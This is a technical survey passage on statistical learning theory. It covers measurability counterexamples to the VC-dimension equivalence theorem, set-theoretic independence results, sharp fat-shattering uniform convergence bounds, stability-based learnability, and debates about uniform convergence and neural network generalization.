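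The first half of the data determines the finitely many sets used in the comparisons, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their frequencies in the second half. Once the estimator for the correct family is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, its candidate passes with high probability, and any other candidate that passes is within $5\varepsilon$ of the truth. As before, the full procedure combines the results for smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$. The theorem settles the conjecture of Cohen and colleagues, since each additional pattern is an estimable family with one member.

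A common rate over the whole family requires more. If finitely many vectors come within $\varepsilon$ of every mean vector, and $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest such number, a similar tournament between candidates achieves expected error at most $7\varepsilon$ for every distribution in the family once

$$n>\frac1{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{N(\varepsilon)}\varepsilon.$$

Devale and colleagues leave open which families with non-separable mean vectors are estimable. For uncountable classes, separability is still sufficient, ignoring measurability problems, but the non-separable case and the best possible rates are also open.

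## When the sets are too irregular to measure

The theorem that finite VC dimension is equivalent to uniform convergence and to learnability applies only to classes that satisfy certain measurability conditions. Authors often omit these conditions because practically every class in use satisfies them. An appendix to *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) says that the step from combinatorial bounds to uniform convergence needs such assumptions, but does not state them exactly. Without them, the theorem can fail. If the Continuum Hypothesis holds, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which the largest gap between frequency and probability is 1 on every sample.

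### Where the proofs need measurable sets

Every concept is measurable by definition, but the largest gap is a supremum over the whole class, and a supremum of uncountably many measurable functions need not be measurable. Let $B$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ whose probability under the uniform distribution is undefined (the axiom of choice provides such sets), and let the class consist of the one-point sets $\{w\}$ with $w$ in $B$. For a single data point, the largest gap is 1 if the point lies in $B$ and 0 if not. The probability that the gap is 1 is therefore undefined, because it would have to equal the probability of $B$.

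This failure is harmless because the gap is at most $1/n$ when the $n$ sample points are distinct, and we can work with the outer probability of a large gap.

Symmetrisation is harder to repair. Swapping points between the real sample and the ghost sample relies on being able to average over the two samples in either order. Fubini's theorem guarantees this for bounded measurable functions, but not for non-measurable ones.

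Learning rules can also cause measurability problems, even for a class with two concepts. In Krapp and Wirth's example, the class is $\{\varnothing, \{0\}\}$, and the rule chooses between the two concepts by whether all the sample points lie in a particular non-Borel set. The samples on which the rule succeeds then do not form a Borel set. Pestov's definition requires a rule's error to be a measurable function of the sample, so a proof of PAC learnability has to find a rule with this property. Krapp and Wirth require only that the successful samples include a measurable event of probability at least $1-\delta$. Under their definition, a consistent rule can pick any concept that fits the sample.

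### The example of Durst and Dudley

Mark Durst and Richard Dudley published the classical counterexample in 1980. It assumes the Continuum Hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the real line. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this claim.

A well-ordering is a linear order in which every nonempty set has a first element. By the axiom of choice, $[0,1]$ has a well-ordering $\prec$, and if we choose one that is as short as possible, every point has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. Under the Continuum Hypothesis, every point therefore has only countably many. The class consists of the initial segments

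$$I_y=\{x:x\prec y\},\qquad y\in[0,1].$$

Each segment is countable, so it is a Borel set. The segments are nested, so the class has VC dimension 1, like the half-lines.

For any sample, the sample points and their predecessors form a countable set, so some $y$ comes after all of them. The segment $I_y$ contains the whole sample, so it has frequency 1, but its probability is 0 under every non-atomic distribution. So the largest gap is 1 for every sample, regardless of size.

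The Continuum Hypothesis is used only to put this order on the interval. Caramanis gives the same example on the least uncountable ordinal, an uncountable well-ordered set in which each point has only countably many predecessors. That version needs no extra axiom, but its domain is an abstract set rather than a standard Borel space.

Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, locates the step where the usual proof breaks down. Take one real data point $X$ and one ghost point $X'$, both uniform on $[0,1]$. Some segment contains $X$ but not $X'$ exactly when $X\prec X'$, so

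$$\sup_C\big(1_C(X)-1_C(X')\big)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }X\prec X',\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If we fix $X$ and average the indicator of $X\prec X'$ over $X'$, we get 1, because all but countably many points come after $X$. If we fix $X'$ and average over $X$, we get 0, because only countably many points come before $X'$. By Fubini's theorem, the set of pairs with $X\prec X'$ is not measurable. We can still introduce the ghost sample, since that step averages over the ghost points with the real ones fixed, but we cannot swap the two samples, because that changes the average from 1 to 0.

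Like half-lines, the segments are nested, and they produce the same number of labellings on any sample of distinct points, so the two classes have the same Rademacher complexity. With 10,000 points, the symmetrisation bound would put the largest gap below 0.03 with 95% confidence, as it does for half-lines, but the segments' largest gap is 1.

Combinatorial structure can't explain the difference. Ben-David proves that in every class of VC dimension 1, replacing each concept $C$ with $C\,\triangle\,F$, for one fixed member $F$, turns the concepts into initial segments of a tree-like order. Half-lines and the segments $I_y$ are both the simplest case, where the tree is a single line. They differ in that the pairs with $x<y$ form a measurable set for the usual order but not for the order that defines the $I_y$.

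Pestov considers the Continuum Hypothesis an unnatural assumption in probability, and cites a 1986 paper by Christopher Freiling about throwing darts at the real line. If two darts are thrown at $[0,1]$, then wherever the first lands, the second almost surely lands later in the order $\prec$. By symmetry, the first should also almost surely land later than the second, which is impossible. Freiling treated this as an argument against the hypothesis.

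### A consistent rule that never learns

Blumer and colleagues turned the example into one where learning fails by adding the whole interval $[0,1]$ to the class, which leaves the VC dimension at 1. Their learning rule returns the smallest segment that contains all the points labelled 1, and it is consistent. If the target is a segment, the returned segment lies inside it and so contains no point labelled 0. If the target is $[0,1]$, every point is labelled 1, so the returned segment contains the whole sample.

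In the second case, though, the rule outputs a countable set. Under the uniform distribution, the error of that set is 1, no matter how many examples the rule receives.

Pestov noticed that the class is still learnable. The learning rule lists $[0,1]$ first, then the segments in order, and returns the first concept that fits the sample. If the target is $[0,1]$, the rule returns it. If the target is a segment and the distribution is non-atomic, all the labels are 0 with probability one, and the rule returns some segment, which has error 0. For distributions with atoms, the earlier argument about well-ordered lists applies, because the rule can return only the target or one of its countably many predecessors.

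Krapp and Wirth describe Blumer and colleagues' class as not PAC learnable, but the example shows only that one consistent learning rule fails. Therefore, without measurability conditions, PAC learnability under all distributions implies neither consistent learnability nor uniform convergence, at least if the Continuum Hypothesis holds.

### Finite dimension under Martin's Axiom

Pestov's theorem of 2011 generalises this reordering. Under Martin's Axiom, a class of universally measurable sets (sets measurable for every distribution) is distribution-free PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. No further condition on the class is needed.

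Martin's Axiom states that if every family of disjoint nonempty open sets in a nonempty compact Hausdorff space is countable, then fewer than continuum many nowhere dense sets (fewer than there are real numbers) cannot cover the space. Donald Martin and Robert Solovay showed that the axiom implies that a union of fewer than continuum many sets of probability zero has probability zero. The proof uses only this consequence.

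Only the implication from finite dimension to learnability needs the axiom. The learning rule, which Pestov had already used for non-atomic distributions, takes a shortest possible well-ordering of the class and returns the first concept that fits the sample. Pestov's written proof covers classes of Borel sets. There are only continuum many Borel sets, so every concept in such a class has fewer than continuum many predecessors, and it is enough to prove uniform convergence over families of fewer than continuum many concepts.

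Countable families of VC dimension $d$ satisfy the usual bound. A larger family is the union of an increasing chain of smaller ones, which satisfy the bound by induction. We fix a sample size at which each smaller family has a gap above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The events where such a gap occurs grow along the chain, and their probabilities take only countably many values, because a well-ordered set of real numbers is countable. We pick one event for each value. The picked events are nested and there are countably many of them, so their union has probability at most $\delta$. Every other event differs from a picked one by a set of probability zero, and by Martin's Axiom the union of these differences also has probability zero. The larger family therefore satisfies the same bound.

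The sample size is the usual one for dimension $d$. Pestov points out, however, that consistent rules can still fail, because the example of Durst and Dudley also works under Martin's Axiom, where its segments have fewer than continuum many points and so probability zero. He also notes that the rule is not constructive, because it depends on a well-ordering from the axiom of choice.

### A counterexample without extra axioms

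Pestov asked whether the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are enough to construct a class of finite VC dimension that is not consistently learnable. In 2026 Campos and colleagues constructed one, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to test ideas and draft proofs. They replaced the countable segments with larger sets of probability zero.

Let $\kappa$ be the smallest number of null sets in $[0,1]$ whose union is not null, where "null" means probability zero under the uniform distribution. This number is uncountable and at most the continuum. Take $\kappa$ such sets and build an increasing chain of Borel null sets $C_\alpha$, each containing the $\alpha$-th of the given sets and all earlier members of the chain. This is possible because fewer than $\kappa$ null sets come before each stage, so their union is null. The union $Y$ of the chain is not null. Let $\mu$ be the uniform distribution restricted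 to a smallest Borel set containing $Y$. Then every $C_\alpha$ has probability 0 under $\mu$, but $Y$ has outer probability 1.

The class consists of the sets $C_\alpha$ together with $\varnothing$ and $[0,1]$. It is nested, so its VC dimension is 1. The rule returns $\varnothing$ if there are no positive examples, $[0,1]$ if some positive example lies outside $Y$, and otherwise the first $C_\alpha$ that contains all the positive examples. For the target $[0,1]$, the rule's error is 1 whenever the whole sample lies in $Y$, an event of outer probability 1 at every sample size.

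This failure is weaker than the one under the Continuum Hypothesis, where the rule fails on every sample. If $Y$ is not measurable, the samples on which the rule succeeds may also have outer probability 1. Such a rule fails the definition of PAC learning that Campos and colleagues use, but under Pestov's stricter definition it would not be a learning rule. In some models of set theory, $\kappa$ null sets never cover a set of positive probability, and $Y$ is never measurable in those models. The construction therefore does not settle Pestov's question under the stricter definition.

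Campos and colleagues leave open whether another rule learns their class, but a rule based on Pestov's reordering does. It lists $[0,1]$ first, then $\varnothing$, then the sets $C_\alpha$ in order, and returns the first concept that fits. If the target is $[0,1]$, the error is 0. If the target is $C_\beta$, the rule always returns one of fewer than $\kappa$ concepts. The proof under Martin's Axiom then works with $\kappa$ in place of the continuum, because under every Borel distribution the union of fewer than $\kappa$ sets of probability zero has probability zero. So ZFC alone proves that some class is PAC learnable under all distributions but not Glivenko–Cantelli for all of them.

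Krapp and Wirth list as open whether any class of finite VC dimension fails to be PAC learnable in their setting, which allows noisy labels and arbitrary domains. For a related task, learnability can depend on the axioms of set theory. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) concerns rules that see only positive examples and must return a member of the class. If ZFC is consistent, there is a class of VC dimension 2 for which ZFC neither proves nor refutes that a deterministic rule of this kind exists, though ZFC does prove that a randomised one exists. No quantity like the VC dimension can therefore characterise deterministic learnability for this task. Such a quantity depends only on finite sets of points and the concepts that shatter them, and these are the same in any two models of set theory that contain the same domain and the same concepts. Yet the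 class can be learnable in one such model and not in the other.

### Conditions that exclude such classes

The simplest remedy is to consider only countable classes, since a supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. The same argument extends to universally separable classes, in which every concept is the pointwise limit of a sequence from one countable subclass. Along such a sequence, the labels on a given sample eventually equal those of the limit, and the probabilities converge, so the largest gap over the class equals the largest gap over the countable subclass.

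The class of all one-point subsets of $[0,1]$ is well behaved but not universally separable, because a sequence of one-point sets converges to $\{t\}$ only if it eventually equals $\{t\}$. It does satisfy a broader condition, called image admissible Souslin. As Caramanis defines it, this means we can index the concepts by a parameter $t$ from an analytic set (a projection of a Borel set), such as $[0,1]$, so that the pairs $(x,t)$ with $x\in C_t$ form a measurable set. A sample has a gap above $\varepsilon$ if some $t$ gives such a gap, so the set of these samples is a projection of a measurable set of pairs. This projection may not be a Borel set, but it has a well-defined probability under every distribution. The pairs form the measurable diagonal $x=t$ for the one-point sets, but the non-measurable set $x\prec t$ for the segments $I_t$.

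Blumer and colleagues call a class "well-behaved" if the sets of samples that their proof uses are measurable. Krapp and Wirth adapt this condition to noisy labels. They require two functions to be measurable for all large enough $n$: the largest gap between sample error and true error, and the largest gap between the error rates on two samples of size $n$. For the segments $I_y$ under the uniform distribution, with all labels equal to 1, the first gap is almost surely constant, and only the second is not measurable.

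| Class | Universally separable | Image admissible Souslin | Well-behaved | Uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-lines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All one-point subsets of $[0,1]$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One-point subsets of a non-measurable set $B$ | no | no | no | yes |
| Durst and Dudley's segments | no | no | no | no |

Krapp and Wirth describe well-behavedness as the minimal requirement of the equivalence theorem. Their proof needs this condition because it takes the expectation of both functions, but the theorem's conclusion can hold without it. For example, the third class in the table converges uniformly in outer probability because it is contained in the second. Krapp and Wirth also show that the condition is unnecessary for distributions on finitely many points.

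### Classes defined by formulas, including neural networks

Krapp and Wirth's main application is to classes defined by a formula. The formula can use the order, addition and multiplication of the real numbers, and possibly further functions such as the exponential. A formula $\varphi(x;w)$ defines one concept for each choice of the parameters $w$. The real numbers with the chosen operations form a structure, which is o-minimal if every subset of the line that such formulas define is a finite union of points and open intervals. Alex Wilkie proved that the real numbers with the exponential function have this property. Adding the sine function would destroy it, because sine has infinitely many isolated zeros.

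Michael Laskowski observed in 1992 that every formula in an o-minimal structure defines a class of finite VC dimension. Each concept is also a Borel set, because it splits into finitely many simple pieces called cells. These results apply to neural networks with a fixed architecture and common activation functions. A network with sigmoid activation $1/(1+e^{-x})$ computes its output from the inputs and weights using arithmetic and exponentials, and the ReLU activation $\max(0,x)$ can be defined using only the order.

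Krapp and Wirth prove that all these classes are PAC learnable, even with noisy labels, if the space of samples of each size is complete, meaning that every subset of an event of probability zero is itself an event. The theorem gives no sample sizes. The completeness condition is also restrictive. It fails for the Borel sets when the data points are uniform on $[0,1]$ and every label is 1, and completing the space for one example does not complete the spaces for larger samples.

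However, this restriction is technical. A formula also defines the set of pairs $(x,w)$ with $x$ in the concept for $w$, so this set is Borel and the class is image admissible Souslin. The equivalence theorem then applies under every Borel distribution, provided we complete the space separately for each sample size, as Krapp and Wirth suggest. For a network on a computer, even this is unnecessary, because the stored weights take only finitely many values, so the class is finite.

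## Real-valued functions, and learning without uniform convergence

A concept assigns 0 or 1 to each point, but regression models and most neural networks output numbers. For such functions, uniform convergence compares averages with expectations instead of frequencies with probabilities. If the functions are bounded, the theory of VC dimension carries over almost completely, provided we ignore differences in value below a chosen size. The theory does not extend to more general optimisation problems, where a learner can succeed under every distribution even though uniform convergence fails.

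### Shattering with a margin

Fix a scale $\gamma>0$. A class $\mathcal F$ of functions fat-shatters the points $x_1,\dots,x_d$ at scale $\gamma$ if there are thresholds $r_1,\dots,r_d$ such that, however we mark the points high or low, some $f$ in the class satisfies

$$f(x_i)\ge r_i+\tfrac\gamma2\ \text{ at the high points},\qquad f(x_i)\le r_i-\tfrac\gamma2\ \text{ at the low points}.$$

The thresholds must be the same for all $2^d$ markings. The fat-shattering dimension $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal F$ fat-shatters at scale $\gamma$, or infinity if there is no largest. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire brought it into learning theory, and it has older roots in approximation theory. For functions with values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension at every scale up to 1.

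If the non-decreasing functions from the line to $[0,1]$ fat-shatter $x_1<\dots<x_d$ at scale $\gamma$, then some function is high at $x_i$ and low at $x_{i+1}$, so each threshold is at least $\gamma$ above the previous one. The thresholds must also be at least $\gamma/2$ away from 0 and 1, so $d\le1/\gamma$. With thresholds $(i-\tfrac12)\gamma$, we can choose $f(x_i)$ to be $(i-1)\gamma$ or $i\gamma$ independently at each point and the values never decrease, so $\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$ points can be shattered. The fat-shattering dimension is therefore $\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$, which is 4 at scale 0.25 and 100 at scale 0.01.

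An earlier definition by David Pollard has no margin and gives this class infinite dimension, yet the sample averages of its functions converge uniformly. Each $f$ is the average, over levels $s$ in $[0,1]$, of the indicators of the half-lines where $f>s$, so the error in its sample average is at most the largest error in the sample frequency of any half-line. The 738 points that are enough to estimate a distribution function to within 0.05 are therefore also enough to estimate the means of all these non-decreasing functions to within 0.05.

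Alon, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, proved that a bounded class of functions is uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. (They write $\gamma$ for half the separation used here, and assume mild measurability conditions.)

To see why the dimension must be finite, suppose it is infinite at scale $\gamma$. For a sample size $n$, let the distribution be uniform on a fat-shattered set of $N$ points, with $N$ much larger than $n$. Some function $f$ is high at the sample points and low at all the others, and some function $g$ is the reverse. The average of $f-g$ on the sample is at least $\gamma$, while its expectation is at most about $-\gamma$. The errors in the sample averages of $f$ and $g$ therefore add up to at least about $2\gamma$, so one of them is at least about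 $\gamma$.

For the converse, the 1997 proof rounds the functions to finitely many values and generalises the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The logarithm of the number of functions that differ substantially on $n$ points then grows no faster than $(\log n)^2$. This logarithm divided by $n$ tends to zero, which is enough for uniform convergence by an entropy criterion of Dudley and colleagues.

Some authors require one threshold for all the points, as in Talagrand's two-level criterion. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) uses this version. A single threshold can give a smaller dimension at a given scale, but the 1997 paper shows that the two dimensions are finite at every scale for the same classes. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (Dhanakshirur and Tewari, 2026) extends the theory to models that predict a probability for each of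 finitely many labels. Under their conditions on the loss, a class of such models is learnable exactly when, for each label, the functions that give its probability have finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale.

### What one scale can guarantee

If we know only that the dimension is finite at one scale $\gamma$, we cannot expect an error below $\gamma$. The class of all measurable functions from $[0,1]$ to $(0,\gamma)$ has dimension 0 at this scale, because no two of its values differ by $\gamma$. But under the uniform distribution, a function in this class can be close to $\gamma$ on the sample and close to 0 everywhere else, so its sample average exceeds its mean by nearly $\gamma$ at every sample size. The best general target is an error of $\gamma+\varepsilon$, where more data reduce only $\varepsilon$.

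The 1997 theorem reached a constant multiple of $\gamma$, at most 12 in the convention used here. In 1998 Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced the constant to anything above 2. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, removed the logarithms from the sample size but kept a constant multiple of $\gamma$ in the error. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, reached $\gamma+\varepsilon$ in May 2026, with logarithms. In October Alon, Hanneke and colleagues achieved both at once. For functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and $d=\mathrm{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$, a sample of order

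$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for error $\gamma+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The optimal bound for sets has the same form.

| Result | Error | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997 | constant times $\gamma$ | extra logarithms |
| Bartlett and Long, 1998 | just above $2\gamma$ | extra logarithms |
| Colomboni and colleagues, 2023 | constant times $\gamma$, plus $\varepsilon$ | optimal order |
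| Aiyer and colleagues, May 2026 | $\gamma+\varepsilon$ | extra logarithms |
| Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, October 2026 | $\gamma+\varepsilon$ | optimal order |

Aiyer and colleagues show that estimating all averages to within $\gamma$, up to an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, is possible for the same classes as predicting with a mean absolute error at most $\gamma/2$ above that of the best function in the class. Long had proved in 2001 that finite dimension is enough for such prediction, though with a larger sample. The functions from $[0,1]$ to $(0,\gamma)$ illustrate the factor of one half, because a learner that always predicts $\gamma/2$ is never more than $\gamma/2$ from any function in the class.

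They apply the result to comparing generative models. A class of test functions defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between any test function's expectations under them. The goal is to choose whichever of two models is closer to the distribution that produced the data. If the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, a large enough sample determines both distances to any desired accuracy. Otherwise, the best possible guarantee is that the chosen model is at most three times as far from the true distribution as the other model, up to a small additive error.

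### How the covers and the chaining combine

Symmetrisation bounds the error by twice the Rademacher complexity, so guaranteeing an error of $\gamma+\varepsilon$ this way requires a complexity of at most about $\gamma/2$. That requires covers of radius close to $\gamma/2$, where the distance between two functions is their root-mean-square difference on the sample. The usual way to build a cover is to collect functions that are far apart until no more can be added, but this loses a factor of two in the radius. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues build the cover directly, refining an idea of Aiyer and colleagues.

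The construction starts with the zero function as the only representative. Suppose that at some stage a representative $g$ is within $\gamma/2+s$ of a function $f$ at nearly all sample points. A point is marked "up" if $f-g\ge\gamma/2$, "down" if $f-g\le-\gamma/2$, and left unmarked otherwise. Shifting $g$ by $s/2$ in the marked direction reduces the error to at most $\gamma/2+s/2$, and at unmarked points a shift in either direction keeps the error within the same bound, so the excess $s$ halves in each round.

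Different functions near $g$ need different shifts, but a short list of shifts is enough. If the markings shattered a set of points, the class would fat-shatter the same points with the values of $g$ as thresholds, so the markings have VC dimension at most $d$. Haussler's covering bound does not apply to the markings because they leave some points unlabelled. A learner can still approximately reconstruct any marking from about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen examples. If we guess these examples and their labels at random, the chance of success does not depend on the sample size, and a theorem about nets turns the random guesses into a finite list. After about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, the cover has radius $\gamma/2+\varepsilon$, and the logarithm of its size is at most a constant times $d\log^3(e/\varepsilon)$.

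Ordinary chaining would lose this precision, because it moves from coarse to fine representatives and works only if the steps become short. Two representatives of the same function at distances $R$ and $r$ from it can be as far as $R+r$ apart, so when the radii approach $\gamma/2$ instead of zero, the bound on the steps approaches $\gamma$.

The solution is to move the finer representative. A function represented by both $y$ and $x$ lies in the ball of radius $R$ around $y$ and the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. If $r<R$, some ball of radius $r$ contains the intersection and has its centre within $\sqrt{R^2-r^2}$ of $y$. With $R=0.101$ and $r=0.1$, the step is therefore at most about 0.014, compared with the earlier bound of 0.201. This lemma and the suggestion to apply nets to the random guesses came from ChatGPT.

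The centre now depends on the earlier choices, so the covers become larger, but only enough to change a constant. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the aligned chain gives

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\alpha+\frac{32}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N(\alpha+t^2)}\,dt,$$

where $N(r)$ is the size of the smallest cover of radius $r$. With $\alpha=\gamma/2$ and the covers above, the integral is at most a constant times $\sqrt d$, because $\log^{3/2}(e/t)$ has a finite integral over $[0,1]$. Doubling the complexity and adding concentration gives the theorem.

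Alon, Hanneke and colleagues prove the matching lower bound by combining two sources of error. They take a class of VC dimension $d$ with values $\pm1$, for which every estimate based on sample averages needs the full order of data, and multiply its functions by $1-\gamma/2$. They then form all sums of these functions with functions that take values strictly between $-\gamma/2$ and $\gamma/2$ and depend on a separate, uniformly distributed coordinate. The added function varies by less than $\gamma$, so the dimension at scale $\gamma$ is still $d$. But the added function can be near its minimum on the sample and near its maximum elsewhere, which contributes an error of $\gamma$ at every sample size. The two errors add up, so reaching a total error of $\gamma+\varepsilon$ takes about as much data as estimating the original class to within $\varepsilon$. Particular classes, such as the non-decreasing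 functions, can still do much better.

### Functions of several sampled points

Some data concern pairs, such as whether user $x$ likes film $y$. If we sample $n$ users and $n$ films, we get $n^2$ pairs, but they are not independent because many share a user or a film. In *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers*, Anderson and Towsner (2026) study classes of functions on pairs using a dimension based on shattering grids. For a class of sets of pairs, it is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters all $d^2$ pairs formed from some $d$ users and $d$ films. The class of all sets $A\times Y$, where $A$ is any set of users and $Y$ is the set of all films, has infinite VC dimension, but its grid dimension is 1 because it cannot separate two films for the same user. Frequencies do not converge uniformly to probabilities over this class, since $A$ can consist of just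 the sampled users. A weaker law holds whenever the grid dimension is finite. If we keep a random half of the $n^2$ pairs and $n$ is large, then with high probability every function's average over the kept pairs is close to its average over the whole grid. They prove this for bounded real-valued functions of any fixed number of variables. In a second law, each pair may also have its own randomness, beyond that of its user and film, and averaging over it changes the grid averages of all the functions only slightly.

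### A learnable problem where fitting the data fails

In classification and bounded regression, learnability under all distributions is equivalent to uniform convergence. Vapnik's general learning setting also includes other problems. The learner chooses a hypothesis $h$ to minimise the expected loss $F(h)=\mathbb E f(h;z)$, where $f(h;z)$ can be any bounded function of the hypothesis and a random example $z$. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes a natural problem of this kind that is learnable under all distributions even though empirical risk minimisation fails.

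The task is to find the centre of a distribution on the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space when each example reveals only some coordinates of a random point $x$. The loss of a candidate centre $h$ is the norm of $h-x$ restricted to the revealed coordinates, which is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $h$.

Suppose $x$ is always the origin and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each coordinate is revealed. The best hypothesis is the origin, with expected loss 0. The events "coordinate $j$ is revealed" behave like the binary-digit sets, so in any finite sample, with probability one, some coordinate $j$ is never revealed. The unit vector $e_j$ in that direction has loss 0 on the sample but expected loss one half. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and a rule that minimises the sample loss can return $e_j$.

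A lucky rule could return the origin instead, since that also has sample loss 0. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the small term

$$0.01\sum_i2^{-i}(h_i-1)^2$$

to the loss, which makes the minimiser unique. If its length were below 1, we could move an unseen coordinate closer to 1 and reduce the sample loss, so its length is exactly 1. Any vector of length 1 has expected loss at least one half in this problem, whereas the origin has expected loss 0.01. More data never help the minimiser.

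### Stability in place of uniform convergence

The problem becomes learnable if we penalise long vectors. Instead of minimising the sample loss $F_n(h)$ alone, minimise

$$F_n(h)+\frac\lambda2\|h\|^2.$$

The proof never compares sample and expected loss over the whole class. It shows that the minimiser hardly changes when we replace one example.

Let $h$ be the minimiser before the replacement and $h'$ the minimiser after it. Suppose that moving a hypothesis by a distance $t$ changes the penalised loss by at most $Lt$. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so at $h'$ the original objective exceeds its minimum by at least $\frac\lambda2\|h'-h\|^2$. But the two objectives differ in only one of $n$ examples, so the excess is at most $\frac{2L}n\|h'-h\|$. Hence

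$$\|h'-h\|\le\frac{4L}{\lambda n},$$

and the loss at any point changes by at most $4L^2/(\lambda n)$.

This limits overfitting because the average gap between expected loss and training loss equals the average effect of replacing an example. When a fresh example $z_i'$ replaces $z_i$, the original answer was not trained on $z_i'$, so its average loss there is its expected loss. The new answer was trained on $z_i'$, so its average loss there equals the original answer's average training loss on $z_i$. In the missing-coordinates problem without the extra term, choosing $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ balances this gap against the error the penalty introduces. With 10,000 examples and $\lambda=0.028$, the answer's expected loss is on average at most 0.03 above the best, in any number of dimensions and for any distribution.

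Uniform convergence still fails after we add the penalty to the loss, because the penalty raises the empirical and expected losses of $e_j$ by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Bounding the length of $h$ in advance does not help either, because the bound would have to depend on the distribution. It has to shrink to zero if $x$ is always the origin, and tend to 1 if $x$ is always the first unit vector.

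Vapnik had argued that learning by empirical risk minimisation requires uniform convergence except in trivial cases, such as a class with one hypothesis that beats all the others on every example. To exclude such cases, he required that, even after we discard every hypothesis whose expected loss is below any chosen threshold, the smallest sample loss still converge to the smallest expected loss among the remaining hypotheses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this requirement also excludes their penalised problem, which is nontrivial because its best hypothesis depends on the distribution.

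Their general criterion uses two properties of a learning rule. A rule is stable if replacing one training example changes its loss at any point by an amount that, averaged over which example is replaced, tends to zero as the sample grows. It is an asymptotic minimiser if its training loss approaches the smallest possible training loss. A problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule is an asymptotic minimiser under every distribution, with the same rate for all of them.

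Such a rule learns because its training loss is nearly minimal and stability keeps its expected loss close to its training loss. For the converse, take any rule that learns and apply it to only $\sqrt n$ of the examples. It still learns, and it is stable because replacing any of the other examples has no effect. Its output has nearly the same loss on the full sample as in expectation, since most of the sample was not used to choose it. To show that this loss is close to the smallest training loss, treat the sample itself as a distribution and draw a much smaller subsample from it. A rule that learns under every distribution comes close to the smallest training loss from this subsample. The subsample is also a random sample from the true distribution, so the same output has nearly the smallest expected loss, and the smallest training loss and the smallest expected loss are therefore close.

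The last step requires learnability under every distribution. For example, if the hypotheses are the finite subsets of $[0,1]$, with loss 0 at points in the set and 1 at points outside it, then every hypothesis has expected loss 1 under the uniform distribution. The rule that returns the sample is therefore optimal under this distribution, but its training loss is 0 and it is not stable.

To apply the criterion, we have to find a suitable rule or prove that none exists, whereas with the VC dimension we can determine whether a class is learnable by inspecting the class itself. In classification, any empirical risk minimiser works if any rule does, but here the choice among near-minimisers matters.

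### The debate about neural networks

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues tested the usual explanations of why neural networks predict well. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. Without explicit regularisation, it fitted the training labels perfectly and classified about 86% of new images correctly. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again fitted all of them, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 10%, which is chance level. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+k$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points in $k$ dimensions.

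The Rademacher complexity of the class of functions such a network can compute is therefore close to its maximum at this sample size, and a bound based on it is vacuous. The sharp bound of 2026 does not help, since the fat-shattering dimension is at least comparable to the number of examples. Training is also not stable under every distribution. With random labels, the training error is 0 and the true error is 90%, so replacing one example must change the error at that example by 0.9 on average. These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every distribution at this sample size, but they leave open a guarantee for real images with real labels.

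Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that uniform convergence can fail to explain generalization even if we consider only the networks that training produces on typical data. In a simplified version of their linear example, each point has a label $y=\pm1$, a signal coordinate equal to $2y/\sqrt n$, and $1000n$ noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables whose squares add up to about 32. The learner multiplies each of the $n$ training points by its label and uses the sum as the weights of a linear classifier.

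For any point, the signal contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. On a new point, the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 1, so the classifier errs about once in 25,000 cases. Reversing the signs of the noise coordinates of every training point gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, but the same classifier gets every point in it wrong, because each has a score of about $4-32=-28$.

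Thus, if a class contains the learner's answers for 99% of samples, then for at least 99% of samples it contains a classifier that misclassifies every point in the sample but has true error near 0. The largest gap between sample error and true error is close to 1 even over the smallest such class, although the learner almost never errs. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained real networks and found that several published bounds grew with the number of training examples while the test error fell.

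One reply is that the misleading classifier in this example fits the reversed sample very badly, so nobody would choose it for that sample. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied a noisy linear regression problem in which the shortest weight vector that fits the data predicts well. They proved that bounding the gap for all vectors in a set cannot explain this success for any choice of set. A uniform bound restricted to short vectors with zero training error does explain it. The older bounds for consistent rules use a similar restriction.

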